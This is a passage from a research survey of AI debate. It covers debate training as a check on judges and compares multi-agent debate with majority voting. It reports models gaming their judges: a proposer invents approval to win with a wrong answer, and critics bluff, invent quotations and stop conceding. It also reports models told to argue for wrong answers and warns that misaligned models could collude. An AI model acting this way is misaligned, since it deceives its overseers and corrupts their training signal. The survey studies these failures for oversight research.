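After training, debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story, while consultants quoted about 70 percent fewer, though that figure is very noisy, and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, a judge not used in their training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

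Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Over training, the judge was right an average of 77 percent of the time with debate, 75 percent when it read speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's, and 68 percent with a single consultant.

The experimenters assigned the sides, so training could improve the debaters' arguments but not their answers. An experiment can test whether debate improves answers only if the proposer chooses its own answer.

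### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer that choice in their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7 percent of the held-out test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The experimenters used an answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that shows roughly how well training could go with perfect rewards.

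| Training set-up | What determines the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| No debate ("A") | The judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate ("AB") | The judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Debate with rebuttal ("ABA") | The judge also reads the proposer's reply | No advantage over AB in preliminary runs |
| True labels | A program compares the answer with the key | 77.3% |

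Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true labels, a gain of two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak is really higher than the judge-alone peak, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison rests on four training runs with debate, three with the judge alone and one with true labels.

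The larger difference came after the peak. Without debate, accuracy soon began to fall while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed there. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and will probably train past it.

To measure judge hacking, the experimenters used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right ones and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

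(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

Suppose that 60 out of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 55 of these and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.68. Later in training, 60 solutions are still right, but the proposer has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 59 right solutions and 35 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.94, while the coefficient drops to 0.22. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without debate and stayed stable for much longer with it.

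A transcript from late in training without debate shows an example of the hacking. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed in the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, which is the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are left, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at any later point or have been typed already. The proposer added invented approval from a critic and a judge to its solution, including "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win.", although this set-up had no critic. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

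In one transcript from debate training, the proposer calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain sum could be about 3.62. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that the sum could never take that value. The judge confirmed this and rejected the solution, although it never found the true minimum itself in pages of working. This matches the theory of debate, in which the critic finds the flaw and the judge only has to check it.

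### Keeping the critic short

In preliminary runs, critiques had no length limit. They grew longer, and because the judge was biased towards long critiques, the critic was soon winning on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic wrote more aggressively and sometimes dominated. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, which the judge never saw.

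They think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. That weakens the main finding, because a developer has to find the right restrictions for each judge and type of task. A critic that wins every debate is easy to notice without an answer key, but subtler hacking would not be. The word limit also has a drawback, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

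Even with the limit, training did not make the critic honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and attack only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received no reward for conceding. Critics with more combative instructions behaved the same way by the end. Some of the critics' attacks identified steps that the proposer had skipped. Others quibbled over the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real, and seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

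Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty hardly matters, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the ideal critic to a lawyer who makes the best available case whatever the facts. The critic they trained fell short of this ideal and often relied on capital letters and demands that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

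To see whether training had settled, the experimenters matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in the run. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40 percent. This is more progress than Guan and Hou's tiny prover and estimator ever made. They saw no clear sign of the cycle Irving's group feared in 2018, in which debaters forget how to refute lies. However, the opponents were only 5 percent of the run apart, so the test could miss a slow cycle.

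### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that could not reason privately and had to give its verdict in fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Training without debate led to hacking even sooner than before. Debate helped, and debate with a rebuttal helped more, nearly matching the accuracy that the unrestricted judge achieved with a critique alone.

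This is the best evidence so far that a reply to the critic can be useful. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals did not change verdicts on untrained debaters, but left open whether they would matter in training. The speeches were poor, however. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied with accusations and capital letters. Both sides were bluffing, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did when the critic had the last word.

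The experimenters also told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. With the ordinary judge, training brought peak accuracy back to about its usual level, with or without a critic, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This is a mild test, as the experimenters say, because a model can learn to ignore an instruction in its prompt more easily than it can lose a goal from earlier training.

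### Better answers from a worse judge

A smaller experiment in 2026 produced better answers, but the judge became less reliable. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On competition mathematics, training with debate produced more accurate answers than training with the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training with true labels. With the longer version of the debate, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions after the first 50 steps.

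The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version, where it spoke twice, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Answers can improve under such a judge because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their rewards matter. Suppose half the attempts are right, and a good judge accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to pressure the judge into rejecting solutions, those rates fall to 30 percent and 5 percent. The judge's accuracy drops from 80 to 62.5 percent, but right solutions still receive 0.25 more reward on average than wrong ones. Training therefore still favours right solutions, though with a weaker signal than before, when the difference was 0.6.

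The result comes from one run per set-up. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement might therefore come from learning to reason within the limit.

### Does the critic need training as well?

If an untrained critic is good enough, developers could avoid much of the work of training two opponents. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether one is good enough by using selection to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right. Picking the highest-scoring of ten solutions imitates a proposer trained to win, and picking the most damaging of ten critiques imitates a trained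 critic. This let the group strengthen either side separately.

The 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in Lean. With no critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking without any training. The same procedure raised accuracy on the puzzles by 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programs and proofs, but selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

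A debate also uses more text than a solution alone, which might explain the gains. To test this, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal contained. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

This control only partly matches the debates, because it accounted for the length of one exchange, whereas each solution's debate score was an average over many critiques. In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, this averaging had a large effect, and choosing the harshest critiques added little except on programs with rebuttals. Averaging was similarly effective in the image experiments described earlier.

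One of the study's examples suggests that the judge was not checking the critiques closely. A program used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. With an ordinary critique, the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre point with two neighbours and claimed that the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6. With that critique, the judge put the chance at zero. The critic was right to reject the formula, but its decisive evidence was false, because the true average is 5: one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return, and three more on average to reach the second.

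Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic, or did worse. This is probably because real training gives the proposer thousands of steps to find and exploit what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting among 50 solutions to one question cannot produce a trick that works on every question. Its critics also had no private reasoning, and often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. With so few questions, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

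### Checking the critic with a tool

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the judge with an external tool that the critic cannot persuade. The critic names one likely error, such as a false date in a biography or an input that breaks a program, and the tool checks only that point. If the error is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the proposer receives 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

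An eight-billion-parameter model trained with the critic's method wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9 percent of the stated facts were correct. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 438,949 checks in training, compared with 76,800 for the critic's method. Wu and colleagues found that critics that kept training worked better than fixed ones. This supports Kenton's team, but the game is too different to settle the matter.

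The method depends on a reliable checker. Biographies were checked against Wikipedia, and programs were checked by running them. Most of the tasks that debate is meant for have no equivalent checker, but many have parts that can be checked reliably. In a research report, for example, a tool could check the calculations while a judge ruled on the conclusions.

A further test by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the difficulty lies in persuading the judge. They used true labels to train a critic in two ways. When rewarded for correctly identifying whether a solution was right, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. It improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

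### What debate training costs

Debate makes learning slower in several ways. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of the usual value to keep two competing players stable. About half of each batch of examples went to training the critic. With a rebuttal, each example trained the model on one of three turns, picked at random, so only about a third went to the original solutions. The proposer and critic were also the same model, so learning one role could interfere with learning the other. Using two models would avoid this but double the memory needed. Debate also requires more complicated software and work to balance the game.

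The small-scale experiment with Qwen3-30B cost about $2.50 per training step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. In each step, the models read about 5 million tokens and wrote about 2 million across 512 debates, and updating the model meant processing another 4 million. Comparing four set-ups with three runs of each would cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

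Using selection to imitate training is also expensive. Arcadia Alignment made about 52,500 calls to the debater model for each question, which cost about $500, while judging cost about $3. A judge ten times as expensive would have raised the total cost by about 5 percent.

The developer pays for debate training only once, since the finished model answers without debating.

None of these experiments gave the training methods equal budgets, but longer training would not have helped the model trained without debate, because its accuracy was already falling. Kenton's team also tried two simpler remedies, and both failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, hacking began sooner. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster.

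Labelling a few hundred problems and stopping training when accuracy on them starts to fall takes fewer resources than debate. In the DeepMind experiment, training without debate and stopping at exactly the right moment would have given 72.6 percent accuracy, only two points below debate. Debate's stability is therefore most useful when no such labels exist.

### Tasks without an answer key

Nobody has yet shown that debate training works on tasks whose answers a program cannot check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one on tasks such as writing a research plan or summarizing a long document. They suggest training small models on these tasks and using a stronger judge that plays no part in training as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training. If a trick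 fools both judges, the results could look good even though the answers have not improved.

Using mathematics problems may have made debate look less effective than it is, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right number. Finding a flaw was therefore not enough, and the judge often had to work out the answer itself. When the judge rules on the quality of the reasoning instead, one serious flaw can be enough to decide.

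The way the training generalised is also a reason for caution. When trained with true labels, the model earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones, but this gap was much smaller when it was trained with a judge. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Training on a few tasks that reward cheating could thus teach a model to cheat widely. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, saw a similar pattern in debates about hidden stories and interpreted it more favourably. Instructions evolved to persuade a judge showed a smaller drop in performance from training questions to new ones than instructions evolved to lead the judge to the truth, and did at least as well on the new questions. They changed only the debaters'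 prompts, not the models, so their result is weak evidence of what long training would do.

Finally, the rewards are informative only if both sides try to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore see debate as a way to keep a reasonably well-behaved model from learning bad behaviour, and would start it before the model has any reason to collude.

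## Do models that debate answer more accurately than one model with the same compute?

Models in judged debate have to convince someone, while the usefulness of multi-agent debate depends on how accurate its answers are. Multi-agent debate is therefore worth using only if exchanging answers improves accuracy more than spending the same compute on models that work independently.

### The first results

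In Du and colleagues' 2023 procedure, each copy of a model answers alone and then revises its answer after reading the others' reasoning. Later systems usually take the most common answer if the copies still disagree after the last round. Du's group mostly used three copies of the model behind ChatGPT and two rounds. Besides the gains in mathematics described earlier, debate raised the accuracy of short biographies from 66.0 percent with a single answer to 73.8 percent, accuracy on exam questions from many subjects from 63.9 to 71.1 percent, and the share of legal moves in a chess test from 29.3 to 45.2 percent. Du's group did not compare these three results with a majority vote because, they said, individual responses were hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but the exam questions were multiple choice, so votes would have been easy to count.

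Debate can produce a correct answer that neither model gave at first, which a vote between their answers cannot do. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a minute. After 40 percent, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the interrupted download, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download, and got the correct total of 160. On 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17. This is a small sample, and ChatGPT might have solved some of the extra problems on a second attempt without any help.

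Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, found that once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produces a new idea, even if the answer is wrong. This is a reason to have an opponent challenge the answer instead of asking the model to try again. In their format, an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" disagrees, and a judge manages the exchange. It worked well only when the opposition was moderate and the judge could end the debate early.

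Within months, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of debate with other methods on seven sets of questions, mainly using GPT-3.5. Debate did not reliably beat a majority vote. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, with every method at its best setting, Du's format scored 64 percent, a vote 60 percent and Liang's format 58 percent. On another set of medical questions, the vote scored 78 percent, Du's format 73 percent and Liang's 72 percent.

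Liang's format did badly partly because the devil had to contradict the angel even when the angel was right. Smit and colleagues therefore added an instruction to agree with the other side a given percentage of the time. Setting this to 90 percent, which leaves little opposition between the debaters, raised the format's accuracy by about 15 points on a sample of the licensing questions and made it the best method on the full set. The sample came from that same set, so the test was not entirely fair to the other methods. On arithmetic puzzles designed to mislead intuition, more disagreement worked better. Finding the right setting for a new kind of question would therefore require some questions of that kind with known answers.

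### What the same calls can do without a debate

A debate between three copies of a model over three rounds, counting the initial answers as the first round, calls the model nine times. If the debate is more accurate than a single answer, the gain could come from the exchange, from having nine attempts, or from both.

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each yes-or-no question in a set correctly. If it answers each question nine times independently, the majority answer is right 73 percent of the time. A nine-call debate that scored 70 percent would beat a single answer by ten points but would still be three points less accurate than a majority vote using the same number of calls.

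Voting makes the answer a model gives most often more likely to win, whether or not it is right. If the model had a 40 percent chance of answering each question correctly, taking a majority vote over nine of its answers would lower its accuracy to 27 percent. Voting helps on a typical benchmark because the right answer is usually the one the model gives most often, even on many questions it sometimes gets wrong.

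*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate by counting the votes before the debate began. It used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. Voting on the initial answers took five calls, and two rounds of debate brought the total to fifteen.

| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
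| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The vote was more accurate than debate with a third as many calls, but the averages somewhat overstate its advantage. For Qwen, the whole difference comes from one set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99 percent and two rounds of debate scored 76 percent. Without that set, debate scored 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2 percent. For Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points without it. In a smaller test on school mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vote scored 94.3 percent and two rounds of debate scored 94.0 percent. These results are stronger evidence that debate failed to improve on the vote than that it reduced accuracy.

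### Why exchanging answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model that represents each copy's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose each of five copies has an urn with ten balls, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. To answer, a copy draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right 60 percent of the time. Each copy then sees all five answers, including its own, and for each one adds a ball marked with that answer to its urn.

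If all five answers are right, each urn now has 11 right balls out of 15, and a copy's chance of being right next time rises to 73 percent. If all five are wrong, it falls to 40 percent. On average, three of the five are right, which gives 9 balls out of 15, or 60 percent again. In general, if an urn holds *s* balls, of which a share *p* are right, and the copy sees *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, the expected share afterwards is

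(*sp* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = *p*.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. It goes up and down, but playing more rounds does not make a profit more likely. The proof requires that the copies whose answers a model receives have, on average, the same chance of being right as that model. Identical copies that all receive each other's answers meet this condition. In Choi's experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round.

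The theorem concerns the average copy. A vote after the exchange can be slightly less accurate than one before it. In the urn example, a vote is right 68.3 percent of the time on the initial answers and 67.5 percent of the time after one exchange. The exchange moves all five copies in the same direction, so their answers are no longer independent.

The weakness of this explanation is that the urn represents answers but not the reasons for them. A careful solution and a careless one each add one ball, and a copy learns nothing by checking either. If models behaved this way, ChatGPT could not have found the right answer to the download problem by reading a wrong one. The theorem therefore shows what happens when critique adds no information, but it does not establish how often that happens.

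### Adding information to the exchange

Choi's group tried changing the debate to favour correct answers. When they prevented copies from abandoning a right answer, accuracy after five rounds on a set of logic questions rose from 50 to 68 percent. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. A usable version gave each copy a 30 percent chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, slightly below the 76.9 percent that the vote achieved without a debate.

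Papers from 2026 change the assumptions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for what each copy learns by checking the arguments. Suppose checking adds five balls in the urn example. If checking is no better than the copy's existing belief, three of these are right on average and the chance of being right stays at 60 percent. If four are right, the urn has 13 right balls out of 20, and the chance rises to 65 percent.

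The same advantage in the next two rounds would raise the chance to 68.3 and then 70.8 percent. The gains shrink because the urn is fuller each round. The copies also read more and more of the same text, so their answers become more alike and the final vote becomes less useful. By the formula in this paper, five copies whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters. Together, these effects could explain why accuracy often improves in the first round or two of a debate and then stops improving or gets worse.

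Liu's group then trained models to check solutions better. The model solves a mathematics problem several times, reads two of its own solutions, which usually have different answers, and then answers again. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers at both stages. After ordinary training, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 54.2 percent with a vote among five answers and 53.6 percent after a round of debate. After this self-debate training, it scored 56.7 percent with the vote and 61.6 percent with debate.

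This is good evidence that models can learn to benefit from reading other solutions, but it does not show that debate beats voting, because the debate took ten calls and the vote five. A vote by the same trained model averaged 65.0 percent with 32 samples on three of the four problem sets and 4 on the other. A fair comparison would use a vote of ten, which could score above or below the debate's 61.6 percent.

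In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have each copy state how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 10, and give more weight to more confident answers. Suppose that right answers in the urn example add 0.8 of a ball on average, and wrong ones 0.4. With three right answers and two wrong ones, the urn then contains 8.4 balls for the right answer out of 13.2, so the chance of being right rises from 60 to about 64 percent. This only works if copies tend to be more confident when they are right. Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu's group trained them to state their confidence more accurately and to take account of the confidence of others.

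The paper also tests starting the debate with more varied answers. The model answers ten times, and a program picks the five answers that differ most from each other. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that the five included a right answer from 79 to 91 percent. Picking varied answers does not change how beliefs move during the debate, and it can make the starting point worse. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, a varied set of five would contain all three wrong answers and only two right ones, whereas a simple vote of all ten would have been correct. The paper's mathematical guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that more variety never lowers the chance of success.

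With both changes, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.2 percent on difficult science questions, compared with 29.0 percent for a vote and 31.6 percent for ordinary debate. On a broad set of exam questions, it scored 71.3 percent, and the vote scored 71.1 percent. Neither comparison used equal compute, because the debate ran for five rounds with five copies, while the vote appears to have counted only five initial answers. The debaters had also received extra training. Zhu and colleagues also found that debates gained more when the initial answers varied more, but the correlations were only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

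### Three debaters or nine votes

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) reports a much more careful comparison, covering 23 open models from eleven developers, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, counting their initial answers as the first. The baseline was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each set had 100 problems, and the table shows accuracy averaged over the 23 models.

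| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate beat a single answer by four points on average, but it had no advantage over the vote. The vote was significantly better on common-sense questions (p = 0.011), and the two were indistinguishable elsewhere. Both methods used the same number of calls, and debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the vote. But debate used about 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the copies reread one another's answers, and it took 1.6 times as long. Matching total tokens would have allowed the vote more answers.

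Most of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. For ten teams that each combined three different models, a vote on the initial answers scored 84.6 percent. The score rose to 87.2 percent after one exchange and stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 percent over three more rounds. This test measures what extra rounds add, but it doesn't hold compute constant, because each round takes three more calls.

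Debate improved the average participant's accuracy, contrary to the simplest version of the urn argument. Across the debates, 7.6 percent of individual answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0 percent from right to wrong. But this doesn't mean that the group gained an advantage over voting. If two out of three copies are right and the third adopts their answer, individual accuracy rises while the majority answer stays the same. The debates also overturned many wrong majorities, but six more independent answers would have corrected at least as many mistakes.

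Ferreira and colleagues also found that context limits can distort such a comparison. For five models that reason at length, the transcripts exceeded the context window, and the models returned empty answers that counted as wrong. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. With larger windows, the difference shrank to 0.06 points.

On a set of graduate-level science questions, a different fault favoured debate. A limit on reasoning length cut off many independent answers before they reached a conclusion, while the debaters could finish sooner by building on what others had written. Debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points, but with the limit corrected, the vote scored 54.9 percent and debate 54.3 percent. Many gains and losses in this literature are only two or three points, so either fault could produce them.

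### A case in which debate came out ahead

Huang and Caragea (2025) report in *MADIAVE* that debate was more accurate than voting with the same number of calls. The models had to identify a product's features, such as the neckline of a dress or the material of a bracelet, from a photograph and a short description. On 1,610 examples, GPT-4o scored 85.7 percent with one answer, 86.7 percent with a vote over ten answers, and 87.9 percent when two copies debated for five rounds, which also takes ten calls.

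The last figure is too high. It matches the result of choosing the best number of rounds for each of the five product types after seeing the scores. A separate table gives 86.8 percent overall for the ten-call debate, although its scores by product type average 87.2 percent. With either figure, debate leads the vote by at most about half a point.

A shorter debate, with two copies and two rounds, took only four calls and scored 87.4 percent, 0.7 points more than the vote of ten. Chance could easily explain the difference, which is about 12 products out of 1,610, because this was the best of seven arrangements. Five copies debating for two rounds took ten calls, as the vote did, and scored slightly lower than the vote, at 86.2 percent.

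Debate may still suit this task better than it suits exam questions. In a debate, one copy can cite a measurement from the description that another missed, while a vote only counts their final answers. The largest gain over voting was for household goods, where Huang and Caragea suggest that the copies could combine evidence from the text and the picture. They gave debate and voting the same number of calls but not the same number of tokens, so the vote could have included more answers for the tokens that debate used.

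### Conformity and shared mistakes

A debate can replace a right answer with a wrong one. When two copies of GPT-4o debated product features, most changes to their answers happened in the first exchange and were improvements. From the next round on, more answers got worse than better. Huang and Caragea suggest that the models give too much weight to each other's advice. Du and colleagues noticed in 2023 that groups of models sometimes settled on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it.

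Pairing a strong model with a weak one makes this worse for the strong one. In the product experiments, the weaker model corrected many of its answers by following the stronger one, while the stronger one abandoned some right answers in response to confident but poorly supported arguments. A user who already has the stronger model may therefore gain nothing by adding a weaker one.

Telling the models to disagree is not a reliable remedy. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that models assigned opposite positions make misleading arguments to win, while models that seek consensus drop useful objections too soon. They propose rewarding models for messages that are informative and true. This worked better than earlier forms of debate when pairs of different models were tested on tasks such as finding errors. *M3MAD-Bench*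 (2026) also found that cooperative debate was more accurate than adversarial debate, but its baselines were single answers, so it does not show that cooperative debate is more accurate than voting.

Voting won't correct a mistake that most copies of a model share, and debate probably won't either. If a model has learned a false date, for example, most of its copies will give that date. Du's group found it very hard to persuade a copy to change an answer that all the copies gave. The best argument for mixing different models is that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

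Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 80 teams, each made up of three different models. Teams of weaker models sometimes scored more than ten points higher than their best member alone, but voting accounts for the improvement. Across the 80 teams, debate scored 88.4 percent, while a vote of nine answers from the same three models scored 89.4 percent. The one-point difference is small but larger than the margin of error, which is about half a point. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate models increased voting's lead.

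Debate fell furthest behind voting in weaker teams. Teams of one medium and two weak models scored 2.9 points lower with debate than with the vote, whereas teams of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher. Debate also beat a vote of fifteen by 2.8 points on exam questions in one arrangement with four different models, the weakest of which took part twice. With so many comparisons, a few such results would be likely by chance. The quality of the members mattered most, with all-strong teams scoring 93.7 percent in debate and all-weak teams 75.6 percent.

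Assigning *personas*, or characters, to copies of a model is an easier way to create variety, but it does not give them different knowledge. Du's group raised accuracy on exam questions from 71.1 to 74.2 percent by telling copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Ferreira's group used stranger characters, such as a pirate captain and a Soviet-era bureaucrat, and average accuracy fell from 84.4 to 81.9 percent. Accuracy fell more with sets of nearly identical characters than with varied ones, so the loss seems to come from playing any character. More relevant roles may do less harm. In Choi's experiments, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2 percent on medical questions after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4 percent for a vote.

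### Would stronger models benefit more?

None of these matched comparisons used one of the strongest models of 2026. The 23-model study deliberately used small open models, and the matched test on product features used GPT-4o, from 2024. Ferreira's group argue that debate has nothing to improve when a frontier model has nearly mastered a benchmark. This is a good reason to avoid easy benchmarks, but it is little evidence of whether debate helps on harder tasks that the strongest models still fail.

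Some evidence hints that debate helps more when the models are more capable. Among three-model teams, debate significantly beat the vote only when all three models were strong. In the self-debate study, the gain from debating after training was 1.7 points for a three-billion-parameter model, 3.5 for a four-billion one and 4.9 for an eight-billion one, although the smallest came from an older model family. A stronger model may be better at recognising a good argument, an ability the urn model leaves out. Elasky and colleagues found that critics help only when they are better than the judge at checking solutions, which also suggests that the benefit depends on ability.

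Stronger models also check their own work more. In the 23-model study, the most effective way to raise accuracy was to have a model reason at length several times and take a vote over its answers. A model that already compares several approaches in its private reasoning may gain less from reading another copy's solution.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of designs. Motger and colleagues reviewed 141 studies and found that in most of them, every model read every other model's full answers before a vote. Researchers had adopted this design mostly by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. The results against debate therefore apply mainly to this design, and apply less to debates in which models have different documents, tools or evidence to share.

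## How much communication does a debate use?

Most of the tokens in a debate are input that the models read, which is why debate used about 3.4 times as many tokens as voting in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison. A language model starts each call with only the text it receives, so the system has to send it the other models' answers before it can respond to them.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose *N* models debate for *R* rounds, counting their first answers as a round. The question is *Q* tokens long and each answer is *L* tokens long.

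- Every model reads the question in every round, which takes *NRQ* tokens.
- Every model writes an answer in every round, which takes *NRL* tokens.
- In each round after the first, all *N* models read all *N* answers from the previous round, including their own. This takes *N*²*L* tokens a round, for *R* − 1 rounds.

The total is

*NRQ* + *N*²(*R* − 1)*L* + *NRL*.

Suppose a question is 100 tokens long and each answer is 300. Three models debating for three rounds use 9,000 tokens, of which 900 go to reading the question, 5,400 to reading earlier answers, and 2,700 to writing answers. A single model answering once uses 400 tokens, including the question. Nine independent answers, which take as many calls as the debate, use 3,600.

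Some systems send every model the whole history instead of only the last round. In round *r*, each model then reads *r* − 1 rounds of answers. Since 1 + 2 + ... + (*R* − 1) equals *R*(*R* − 1)/2, the middle term becomes *N*²*L* × *R*(*R* − 1)/2.

| Debate | Reading the question | Reading answers | Writing | Total | Same number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 3 rounds | 900 | 5,400 | 2,700 | 9,000 | 3,600 |
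| 6 models, 5 rounds | 3,000 | 43,200 | 9,000 | 55,200 | 12,000 |
| 6 models, 5 rounds, full history | 3,000 | 108,000 | 9,000 | 120,000 | 12,000 |

Doubling the number of models doubles the amount they write but quadruples the amount they read from one another. Adding rounds matters less if the models read only the latest answers, because each round then adds the same amount of text. If they read the full history, each round adds more than the one before.

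Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, derive the same count for models that read only the last round, and their measurements mostly agree with it. For three models and two rounds, the formula gives 5,100 tokens for the debate and 2,400 for six independent answers, so the answers use 0.47 times as many tokens. The measured ratio was between 0.43 and 0.53 in most of their tests but higher in some, reaching 0.99, perhaps because the formula assumes that answers stay the same length from round to round. The effect of debate on accuracy varied widely. On school mathematics, debate scored 91.8 percent and the vote 83.6 percent with one small model, but with another, debate scored 81.2 percent and the vote 88.8 percent.

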